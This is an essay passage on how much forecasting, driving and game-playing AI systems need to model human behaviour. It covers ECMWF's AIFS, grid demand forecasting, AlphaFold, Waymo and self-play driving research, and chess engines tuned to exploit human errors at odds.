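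The network first learns to predict six hours ahead on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. This training reduces the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and recorded values, with less weight on the upper atmosphere. In a second stage, the network forecasts up to 72 hours ahead in twelve steps, so that it learns to work from its own imperfect predictions. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes the same two stages for the operational system. ECMWF also has a version that issues many forecasts at once, which is trained with a score for probabilities instead of the squared error (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024).

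ECMWF scores the forecasts against its own later estimate of what the atmosphere did and against weather station readings. In 2023, AIFS had a lead of 12 to 24 hours over ECMWF's physics-based model in forecasts several days ahead, so at best its six-day forecast was about as good as the physics-based model's five-day forecast. AIFS also predicted the January 2025 snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days in advance, although its training data held no clear precedent.

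Moldovan and colleagues list every variable the model uses. The list includes the time of day and the day of the year, which determine the sun's position, but it does not include the day of the week, public holidays, population or traffic.

### Why people add so little to the forecast

People affect the weather. Cities are warmer than the surrounding fields, irrigation moistens the air, and aircraft leave trails of cloud. But most of these effects last, so the starting snapshot already contains them. A forecaster who can see that the air over Birmingham is warm gains little from learning that a million people live there. The snapshot serves the same purpose as the electricity meter on the office lamp. Anything new that people do between now and Thursday will have a tiny effect on Thursday's wind compared with the error in the snapshot.

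A cause can have enormous effects even when information about it does not reduce forecast error. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow, so a barbecue this evening could in principle decide whether a storm reaches Britain next month. That would make people very consequential in a causal sense, which seems to support the premise. But a forecaster could not use a report of the barbecue without also knowing about every other disturbance of that size, down to individual gusts and flocks of birds.

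### How a grid operator forecasts demand

An electricity grid stores little energy, so its operator has to match generation to demand from second to second and needs a rough forecast of how much power people will use. In Britain the operator is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). *Balancing Programme Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) describes NESO's machine-learned demand model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) trained on about five years of data. Every half hour the model issues a new forecast for the next 48 hours. Its inputs are the last seven days of demand in each region, recent and forecast weather, a forecast of solar output, the date and time, and special events. NESO also predicts wind power, using weather forecasts from ECMWF and one other centre.

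The calendar has a different role in forecasting electricity demand. Suppose that demand at nine in the morning is 30 gigawatts (GW) on weekdays and 25 GW at weekends, and nothing else varies. A forecaster who knows the day of the week will make no error, while one who doesn't and always predicts the average, about 28.6 GW, will have a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 2.3 GW.

In practice, knowing the weekday helps less, because last week's demand already contains the weekly rhythm. Past demand can't show that next Monday is a bank holiday, which is one reason to list special events separately. The operator also has to deal with clock changes, which make people get up an hour earlier or later relative to the sun but don't affect the atmosphere. Milek's *How do we forecast energy usage when the clocks change?* explains that the forecasters model winter time and summer time separately.

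All of this amounts to a statistical human model of when a population cooks, works and sleeps.

### A penalty shootout and a million kettles

Televised football is a harder test, since viewers' behaviour depends on suspense. When England's 1990 World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended after a penalty shoot-out, British demand jumped by 2,800 megawatts (MW), the largest surge of this kind on record. NESO (2026) compares it to switching on more than a million kettles at once. Surges have become smaller since then. Half-time in the final of the 2024 European Championship produced a surge of 1,300 MW. National Grid ESO's *It's coming ohm*, published under NESO's former name, attributes the decline to streaming and on-demand viewing, because programmes no longer end for everyone at the same moment.

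A forecaster can do without the obvious psychological explanation for the 1990 surge, which is that people wanted tea and would not leave the room while the next penalty might decide the match. The size of a surge depends on how many people are watching and at what hour, and earlier matches are a guide to both. Before the 2026 World Cup, NESO expected up to 800 MW for England's opening match but no more than 200 MW for Scotland's late-night games. The exact minute of a surge is harder to predict because it depends on the football, but control room staff can watch the match to see when it is coming.

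### The spring of 2020

This kind of statistical model relies on habits staying roughly the same. In March 2020 governments across Europe ordered people to stay at home, and habits changed within days.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied what happened to the type of model that the French utility EDF relies on. There is a separate model for each half hour of the day, and each one adds up a few effects:

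demand = weekday effect + a × yesterday's demand + b × last week's demand + effects of season, temperature and long-term trend

Such models usually miss French demand by about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown, when demand on ordinary weekdays came to look like Saturday demand, they missed it by around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

The error probably lasted for weeks, even though the model receives yesterday's demand, because only part of the forecast depends on recent demand. Suppose that a and b add up to 0.7, and that demand drops from 100 to 85 and stays there. After a week both of the earlier readings are 85, but the other terms still contribute 30, as they did before the pandemic. The forecast is therefore 0.7 × 85 + 30 = 89.5, which is about 5% too high, and it will stay too high until someone refits the model.

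Results elsewhere were mixed. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared the errors in grid operators' day-ahead forecasts from April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, while Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. These figures are rough because they come from a random selection of days. In Britain, demand was at times 20% lower than National Grid ESO would otherwise have expected, but the operator still met its target for forecast error in May (National Grid ESO, 2020). It missed in August, with an average error of 510 MW against a benchmark of 447 MW, according to Current News' *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks* (2020), which pointed to disrupted holiday plans. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations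 during COVID-19* (2021) found that errors in most American markets were larger before May and then shrank, and judged the overall effect "rather limited". Overall, the lockdowns made demand forecasts significantly worse, but the effect was mostly temporary and operators could manage it.

The repairs are more informative than the errors, because they gave the models fresher or richer statistics about groups and involved no psychology. Obst and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, to update the weights in the French model as new readings came in. They also adjusted the model to data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier. These methods brought its accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level. Chen and colleagues added data from Apple and Google on how much people were travelling, which cut errors in their simulations to less than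 a third of those of conventional methods.

The calendar had indicated what people would do, much as the engineer's van indicated that she was in the building. Offices were open on Tuesdays until a government closed them. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem covers this kind of change. The French model had not learned what made Tuesdays busy, and people who understood the stay-at-home order had to step in. But knowing the cause of a change is not enough to know its size. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) gave a model the dates of the lockdowns after the fact. The model estimated that demand fell by 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, but the break in demand remained hard to capture.

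### What the same lockdowns did to weather forecasts

The lockdowns also reduced the data available for weather forecasts, because fewer planes were flying. Airliners measure wind and temperature as they fly and send some of the readings to weather centres. In early March 2020 ECMWF was using about 600,000 aircraft reports a day. By late April it had fewer than 150,000.

ECMWF's *Drop in aircraft observations could have impact on weather forecasts* estimates the effect of losing aircraft data, using experiments that ran the forecasting system with and without it. Removing all the aircraft reports made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature up to 15% worse at the heights where airliners cruise, but made forecasts of surface air pressure at most 3% worse.

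Ying Chen (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast*, reported a large deterioration in surface forecasts over regions with busy air traffic. The finding rests on comparing 2020 with earlier years, and the weather in the spring and summer of 2019 was unusually easy to predict. The accuracy of the main global forecasts in spring 2020 stayed within the range of previous springs, partly because satellites, which supply most of the useful data, kept working normally. The experiments with and without aircraft data are better evidence because they hold the weather fixed, and they suggest a modest effect concentrated high in the atmosphere.

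The same event disrupted both forecasts, but information about people could repair only the demand forecast. Travel data improved it because travel is related to how much electricity people use. Even a complete explanation of why passengers were staying at home would not have improved the weather forecast, which had too few wind readings over the Atlantic.

Other traces of people in weather data are fainter. The number of aircraft reports dips every Sunday. ECMWF's engineers also upgrade the software that estimates the state of the atmosphere, and each upgrade slightly shifts the data, so Moldovan and colleagues recommend retraining AIFS regularly on recent estimates. These traces could start to matter if the task changed. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that predicts directly from observations, without first combining them into an estimate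 of the whole atmosphere. If such a system had to predict how many reports would arrive and from where, airline timetables would be useful, though the wind itself would still not depend on them.

### Proteins and the people who measure them

The target of protein structure prediction has even less to do with people. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined largely by its sequence and the laws of physics. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence and related sequences from other organisms. The related sequences help because positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. In a blind test that year, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to proteins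 bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

DeepMind trained these systems largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories. People decided what went into it. They favoured proteins that matter to medicine or form crystals easily, and measured some many times. DeepMind partly compensated for this by grouping similar chains and drawing less often from the large groups during training.

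For a protein with one stable shape, the laboratory's reasons for choosing it add nothing once the sequence is known. Some proteins switch between two shapes, though, and laboratories may have measured one of them far more often, perhaps because a drug holds the protein still. A predictor that engineers score against the archive would gain from picking up this preference. If they scored it against the mixture of shapes in a living cell, the same preference would make it worse. At most, then, the archive rewards a thin statistical human model of what structural biologists like to measure. (Medical records hold much heavier traces of this kind, because doctors decide whom to test.)

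AlphaFold is a serious counterexample to the claim that any capable system needs to model people. It solved a problem biologists had worked on for half a century, and knowledge of human behaviour would have been almost no help.

### Most consequential for what?

Whether people are the most consequential part of an environment depends on what a system has to predict, how far ahead, and how precisely.

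Human activity becomes relevant again when a model forecasts air pollution instead of weather. In October 2026, ECMWF introduced AIFS-COMPO, which adapts the design of AIFS to forecast pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide, ozone and fine particles up to ten days ahead (ECMWF, 2026). These forecasts cover the same air over the same horizon, but pollution also depends on emissions. Traffic produces much of the nitrogen dioxide in cities, so the day of the week helps predict pollution there, though it doesn't help predict wind.

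How much a forecast depends on human behaviour varies with the time horizon, but not in a simple way. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) forecasts the weather up to six weeks ahead. Most of the information in the starting snapshot is gone after about two weeks, and the forecast then depends on slow, large-scale patterns in the atmosphere, not on human activity. Over several decades people become central, because their greenhouse gas emissions warm the climate. For electricity demand, a forecast half an hour ahead depends mostly on the latest reading, while habits and holidays matter a great deal a day or two ahead. Beyond two weeks, according to NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), specific information about behaviour becomes less useful, and forecasters rely on typical weather and changes in underlying demand. Over years, different human facts matter most, such as how many households buy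 electric cars.

The precision required matters just as much. Suppose that a football match adds 600 MW to demand for ten minutes on a day when demand averages 25 GW. The match adds 100 megawatt-hours to the roughly 600,000 the country uses that day, or about one part in 6,000. A forecaster who only has to predict the day's total can ignore it, but an engineer who has to keep supply and demand equal from second to second has to account for the extra 600 MW.

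NESO expects its forecast errors to grow in the years to 2030, partly because more consumers will respond to prices, for instance by charging a car when power is cheap. A model of past habits is poor at predicting how people will respond to a price that nobody has offered before. To forecast demand when consumers respond to prices, a system has to predict how households will react to a given price at a given hour. This requires a behavioural model of humans, but the model need not represent what they believe.

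## Driving among people

A driverless car acts, whereas a forecasting system only issues predictions. People nearby react to the car's movements, so its planner has to take those reactions into account.

Roboticists first ran into this problem indoors. A robot crossing a busy hall typically predicts where each pedestrian will walk, then looks for a path that avoids them all. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure of this approach that they called the "freezing robot" problem. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes needless evasive moves.

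Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate or more certain predictions of each person's path would do little to prevent the freezing, although uncertainty does force a robot to keep clear of more of the floor. If people walked down a corridor in rows that filled its whole width, a robot would find no gap even if it knew exactly where each of them would walk in its absence. People get through such crowds because others turn a shoulder or shift half a step to let them pass. The robot lacks information about how people will respond to it, and a planner that treats pedestrians as moving obstacles could not use that information.

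In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built a model of cooperative collision avoidance. It assigns probabilities to sets of paths, each containing one path for the robot and one for each pedestrian, and gives higher probabilities to sets in which everyone keeps apart. They studied its effect on navigation in 488 runs through real crowds.

### A merge that depends on the other driver

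The same thing happens on roads. Suppose a driverless car is waiting at the end of a slip road, beside a slow and crowded lane. The gaps between cars are too short, and it would wait 60 seconds on average for a long enough one to appear by chance. Or it can signal and edge towards the lane, which takes five seconds. With probability p, the next driver drops back and lets it in. Otherwise it stays where it is and tries the driver after that.

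The car needs 1/p attempts on average, so merging takes an average of 5/p seconds, or about 17 seconds if p is 0.3. Edging over is faster on average than waiting for the traffic to thin whenever p is above 5/60, or about 0.08. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles in effect sets p to zero, so it waits the full minute, or never merges if the traffic never thins.

Setting p to 1 would be worse, because a car that moved over without checking for a response would cut in on an unwilling driver seven times out of ten.

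The figure of 0.3 is a statistical human model, and a behavioural one would help further. If the car can tell from how a driver slows down or closes the gap whether that driver will yield, it can let the unwilling ones pass, at two seconds each, and signal only to someone who will make room. On average 2.3 unwilling drivers pass before a willing one arrives, so the expected wait falls by seven seconds to 2.3 × 2 + 5, or about 10 seconds per merge. Neither model requires the car to represent why a driver is willing.

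### How Waymo's cars predict other road users

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, outlines its driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and a richer numerical summary of the scene. A vision-language model runs alongside it to help with rare situations, such as a burning vehicle next to a lane that is physically clear. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini and then adapted it to driving. A "World Decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. A separate layer checks the car's path for safety.

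Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a Waymo research model that does the predicting. Its inputs are:

- the position, heading, speed and size of each nearby road user over the last five seconds;
- the shape of the surrounding road;
- the recent states of the traffic lights.

The output is a set of paths for eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The model builds these paths in small steps, much as a language model builds a sentence from words:

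P(all moves | S) = product over steps t and road users m of P(move of m at t | everyone's moves before t, S)

Within a single step, the model treats road users as independent of each other, but its predictions for each step depend on what everyone did earlier. If one car edges over, the car behind it can brake a moment later. Unlike a planner that predicts each driver separately, the model can represent a merge that works only because somebody yields.

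Waymo trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers and scored them by log loss on what the road users in the recordings did, a measure that rewards only accurate prediction. The error fell steadily as Baniodeh and colleagues used more computing power. They then adapted the models to steer a simulated car, and the models trained with more computation failed less often. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

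Another experiment left Waymo's own car out of the training data, so the model learned only from other road users. It could still predict the car's path reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of recorded driving by the car itself. Learning to predict drivers and learning to drive seem to be largely the same task.

This is a behavioural model of humans. It represents a pedestrian as a moving box, with no information about where she is looking or whether she has noticed the car. Representing people this way is usual in the field. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 survey, notes that existing methods don't cover all the factors that influence how road users move. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model.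 Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does.

The cars on the road use cameras and a model with general knowledge in addition to boxes. They do well around people. Waymo (2026) reports that over 270 million miles, its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. They still have trouble elsewhere, and in November 2026 California ordered them off its freeways after encounters in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

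### A driving policy that never saw a human drive

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system that a team at Apple trained without any human driving data. The team used self-play, in which a system learns by acting with copies of itself. The method had already produced superhuman players of board games. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. A single neural network controls them all and learns from all their experience. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

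Identical drivers might have learned to rely on each other's habits, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied them in several ways:

- **Priorities.** Each road user gets its own random penalties for such things as collisions, uncomfortable braking and running red lights. The base penalty for a collision is anywhere from 0 to 3, where reaching a waypoint earns 1. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
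- **Bodies.** Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres, and acceleration and top speed also vary.
- **Lapses.** Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

A driver receives its own priorities as an input but not those of its neighbours. It observes only their position, orientation, size and speed.

The team then tested the trained network, called a policy, on three benchmarks without any further training. Each score is out of 100.

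| Benchmark | Other road users | Best earlier system | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three tests) | Vehicles that follow rules; scripted hazards such as a pedestrian darting out | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Vehicles that follow a formula; replayed pedestrians | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Vehicles that follow a formula along recorded human routes | 94.3 | 99.2 |

Waymax provides no overall score, so the team created one from progress, collisions and driving off the road. In another test, the policy drove among copies of itself, with every copy set to drive safely, and averaged over 3 million km between incidents.

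No human reacted to the policy in any of these tests, although the paper describes some of them as taking place among human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings of real traffic supplied the starting positions. A formula called the Intelligent Driver Model then set the other vehicles' speeds, accelerating each one towards a preferred speed and braking as the gap ahead closed. The pedestrians in nuPlan repeated their recorded walks whatever the car did. In four of the policy's 15 collisions there, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. The scenes in both benchmarks last less than 15 seconds. The scores show that the policy can cope with traffic quite unlike its own copies, but not how real drivers would respond to it.

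A separate test measured how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. The policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system trained on human data and 0.72 for recordings of real road users. But even a policy that keeps everyone stationary scored 0.50, so good and bad policies score close together.

### A model of road users in general

The self-play policy never outputs a prediction of anybody's movements, but its choices depend on what others do. It turns left if an oncoming car yields and waits otherwise. Since the network has no memory, it responds only to the current situation and can't take into account that a particular driver has already cut in twice. It has learned how road users of a given size, position and speed tend to behave.

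Whether that counts as a human model depends on whether the information is about people. The simulated drivers were trying to get somewhere and, mostly, to avoid a crash. Human drivers have the same aims, and much of the information therefore applies to them too. The policy contains a behavioural model of road users in general, which works as a human model wherever people behave like the simulated drivers.

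The training also used more human input than it appears to. The lanes and traffic lights came from human roads, and the designers supplied the knowledge that drivers sometimes fail to look. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

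Even so, the result weakens Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion that training in a virtual world makes human models much less likely. Keeping human recordings out removes the pressure to model people in order to predict those recordings. But if the virtual world contains other agents whose reactions affect the system's success, there is still pressure to model those agents in order to plan, and the system may learn a model of them that partly fits people.

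How well a planner trained by self-play fits in with other drivers depends on how varied its simulated agents were. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners that had learned by self-play with a simple reward. The planners almost never caused a collision with their own copies, but they did much worse among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not close the gap. The paper calls Gigaflow's approach of giving agents varied priorities a compelling solution, though one that takes a lot of computation.

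### Local customs

Many traffic conventions are partly arbitrary, because several would work if everyone followed the same one. A policy trained by self-play only has to find a convention that works with copies of itself. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in the style of Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed. A line on the side road marked where that car should give way.

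None of the cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way when the other car should have. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scene. Yielding in the wrong order does no harm when copies of the policy drive all the cars, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

Sisask and colleagues did not penalise cars for crossing the line, so training gave the policy no incentive to follow the custom. Their networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, which almost never broke the stop-sign rule in its CARLA tests. A designer who knows about a custom can add a reward for it, although Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded.

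The alternative is to use a small amount of human data. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward for arriving without crashing or leaving the road. It caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when driving among replayed human road users. They then trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from that network's behaviour. The collision rate fell to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on the same 30 minutes without self-play caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes.

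The policy with human data also kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions, and took about two-thirds longer to reach its destination. On this evidence, self-play can teach most of the skill, and surprisingly little human data is needed to pick out the way people drive from the other ways that would work. The replayed humans could not react here either, and the recordings came from American cities, so Tartu would probably need its own recordings. The truck developer PlusAI (2026) likewise describes its self-play as "anchored in real miles".

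### Gestures and children

More self-play would not teach these policies to understand gestures, because their inputs are limited to such things as position, size and speed, and don't include a cyclist's outstretched arm or a driver's wave. A car with cameras can detect a wave, but it still has to learn what waving means, and it can't learn that from simulated drivers that never wave. It could learn from recordings that a driver who waves usually stays put. That would be a behavioural model, even though the obvious explanation of a wave is that one person wants another to know something.

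Children are harder, because they move in ways that the simulated pedestrians do not. *SHRED* (2026), which trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with separate rules of movement, notes that all of Gigaflow's road users share the same vehicle-like dynamics. Gigaflow's pedestrians therefore never trip or turn back for a dropped toy. In the Tartu study, pedestrians followed fixed paths. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the policy drove behind them in 71% of scenes, crossed in front of them in 15%, and stopped in only 14%. Passing close behind an adult who keeps walking is usually safe, but a small child may stop or turn back.

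In August 2026 a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo car approached. Her father said the car stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo said the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Both could be right, since a car can have enough room to stop and still come far too close for a parent.

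Traffic law sometimes removes the need to predict what a child will do. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, whether or not a child is in sight. To follow this rule, a car needs to recognise the bus and its stop sign, but it doesn't need to model the children's behaviour. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 over its cars' behaviour around school buses, and Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked.

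## Playing against people and playing with them

Drivers both compete and cooperate with everyone else on the road. Games can separate competition from cooperation. In some, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and in others the players succeed or fail together. A program can play superbly against people without any information about them, but the methods that make this possible often produce programs that cooperate poorly with people.

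### A strategy that is safe against anyone

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that the winner of each round takes one point from the loser and that ties score nothing. A player who picks each option a third of the time, at random, averages zero whatever the opponent does. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every game with two players, opposed interests and a finite number of options has a safe strategy of this kind. If u(x, y) is the first player's average gain when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y, then

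max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

The left side is the most she can secure against an opponent who knows her strategy and responds as harmfully as possible. The right side is the lowest gain the opponent can hold her to. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium strategy for her is one that attains the left side. If she uses one, she gets at least v on average against any opponent, whether a beginner, a champion or a machine. This is called the minimax guarantee, and she can work out the strategy from the rules alone.

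She may still be giving up points. Suppose her opponent chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If she knows this and always plays paper, she wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, which earns her 0.25 points per round, while equilibrium play still earns zero. She can easily detect the habit in 100 rounds, because this opponent will play rock about 50 times and a player who chose evenly would rarely play it more than 43 times.

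A player who uses this information gives up the guarantee that equilibrium play provides. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses one point per round. If he keeps his old habit with probability q and otherwise plays scissors, paper beats equilibrium play only when 0.25q > 1 − q, or q > 0.8. When q is below 0.8, the player does better to ignore her model of the opponent.

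### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of superhuman play without human data. In 2017 it mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Earlier chess engines such as Stockfish relied on human knowledge programmers had written into them. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, after which it was stronger than the reigning computer champion, a version of Stockfish.

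AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before it plays, it explores possible continuations, repeatedly following the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The second term sends the search to promising moves it has rarely tried. As visits accumulate, Q outweighs the second term, and the search concentrates on the best moves it has found for each side. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. Later programs that prove theorems were based on the same method.

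AlphaZero's search predicts the moves of a strong player in general, not those of a human in particular. In training, it never learns that people overlook backward knight moves or tire in the fourth hour. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an agent must model people to beat them.

The minimax guarantee holds only for exact equilibrium play, though, and self-play only approximates it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learned by self-play, and it won more than 97% of its games. Human experts could learn the program's strategy and use it themselves. Information about a particular opponent can therefore decide a game even when both players are far from perfect, although in this case KataGo's opponents benefited from it.

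### Winning from a lost position

Chess at material odds removes AlphaZero's other advantage, a fair start, because the stronger side begins without a knight, a rook or even its queen. A perfect opponent would win every time from there, so minimax play guarantees the stronger side nothing better than a loss.

Minimax also does not distinguish between moves that lose against perfect play. Suppose a program has two such moves. After the first, its opponent has ten winning replies, and a master finds one of them 99% of the time. After the second, only one reply wins, and a master finds it 70% of the time. Minimax ranks the moves equal, but against the master the second saves the game 30 times as often. To prefer it, the program needs information about which replies its opponent is likely to miss.

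Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, has versions made for this kind of game. The first used ordinary Leela with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assess positions as if its opponent were weaker. Developers then trained networks for specific handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games as knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play.

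Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers. His *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the developers used between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network, a manageable number because they started from a network that already played well. Their first human-like opponents included Maia. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes it as a Leela-style engine trained only on games between people. Maia predicts the exact move a person will play up to 53% of the time, compared with around 43% for versions of Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

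Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours in these games. The network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how people play with the other. When the search reaches a position where it is the opponent's turn, the network assigns higher probabilities P to the replies a person would choose. The developers deliberately included this behavioural model of humans.

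Ordinary search gradually loses the model of the opponent because, as it explores more continuations, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies until it again assumes perfect play. Joshi's search-contempt prevents this. Once the search has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it stops adjusting how often it tries each reply there and samples further replies in the proportions reached so far. If the limit is ten visits and seven of them went to a tempting blunder, the search will keep sampling that blunder 70% of the time, even if deeper analysis clearly refutes it. The search for Leela's own moves continues as before.

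Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the results worse, because it produced a more accurate answer to the wrong question. Search-contempt also raised the online programs' ratings against people by about 150 points, which is enough to score roughly 70% against previously equal opponents.

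### Results against grandmasters

Two matches at knight odds come close to a before-and-after test of the special training. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), David Navara easily beat ordinary Leela with its contempt setting on in March 2024. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost to the specialised network. The table gives the results of these and some other matches from Leela's side.

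| Opponent | Handicap | Minutes per player | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, 2024 (ordinary network) | Knight | Mostly 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Awonder Liang, 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | 60 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

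Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, did comparatively well against the chess engine Leela when it started without a knight. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. In a later public challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Titled players played hundreds of these games, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished with a positive score, 20 to 14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

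People do much better when they have time to think. Benjamin won his match at the slow pace, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Later in the same discussion, Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 at three minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) shows the same contrast at rook odds. Leela performed at a rating of 2321 there, when its opponents had 90 minutes, and at 2909 in earlier three-minute games against elite grandmasters. In the slow games, everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some people lost with 92%. Information about human errors is less useful when people make fewer of them, and it would be useless against a perfect opponent.

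It is harder to say how much of Leela's success depends on information about *people*. The matches with Navara and Liang totalled only 24 games. Some of what the special networks learned is also good advice against anyone, such as avoiding even exchanges, since being behind 8 to 9 is better than being behind 4 to 5. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports developers' tests in which the odds programs did far better than normal engines against opponents trained on human games. Kaufman expects a smaller but clear advantage against traditional engines too. Training against an engine that makes non-human mistakes would help separate the effect of information about people from that of generally good play.

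Even on a generous reading, the network's model of humans is fairly limited. It captures which moves strong players tend to choose in a position but not why they choose them, and the same network is used against both Nakamura and a club champion.

### When the players share a goal

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each can step to the left wall or the right wall, and both score a point if they choose different walls. "I take the left wall and you take the right" is an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone, and so is the reverse. Both equilibria give each player a point, but if one player follows the first and the other follows the second, they step to the same wall and score zero.

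This cannot happen when interests are opposed. In a two-player game of that kind, any equilibrium strategy for one side combined with any equilibrium strategy for the other gives the value v. In the corridor, however, a player can guarantee only half a point on average, by choosing at random. If 90% of people take the right wall, a player who knows this can average 0.9 by taking the left. Knowing the custom is therefore worth 0.4 of a point per meeting, and players can't learn it from the rules. Self-play will settle on one custom or the other, as it did with the cars that gave way in the wrong order in Tartu.

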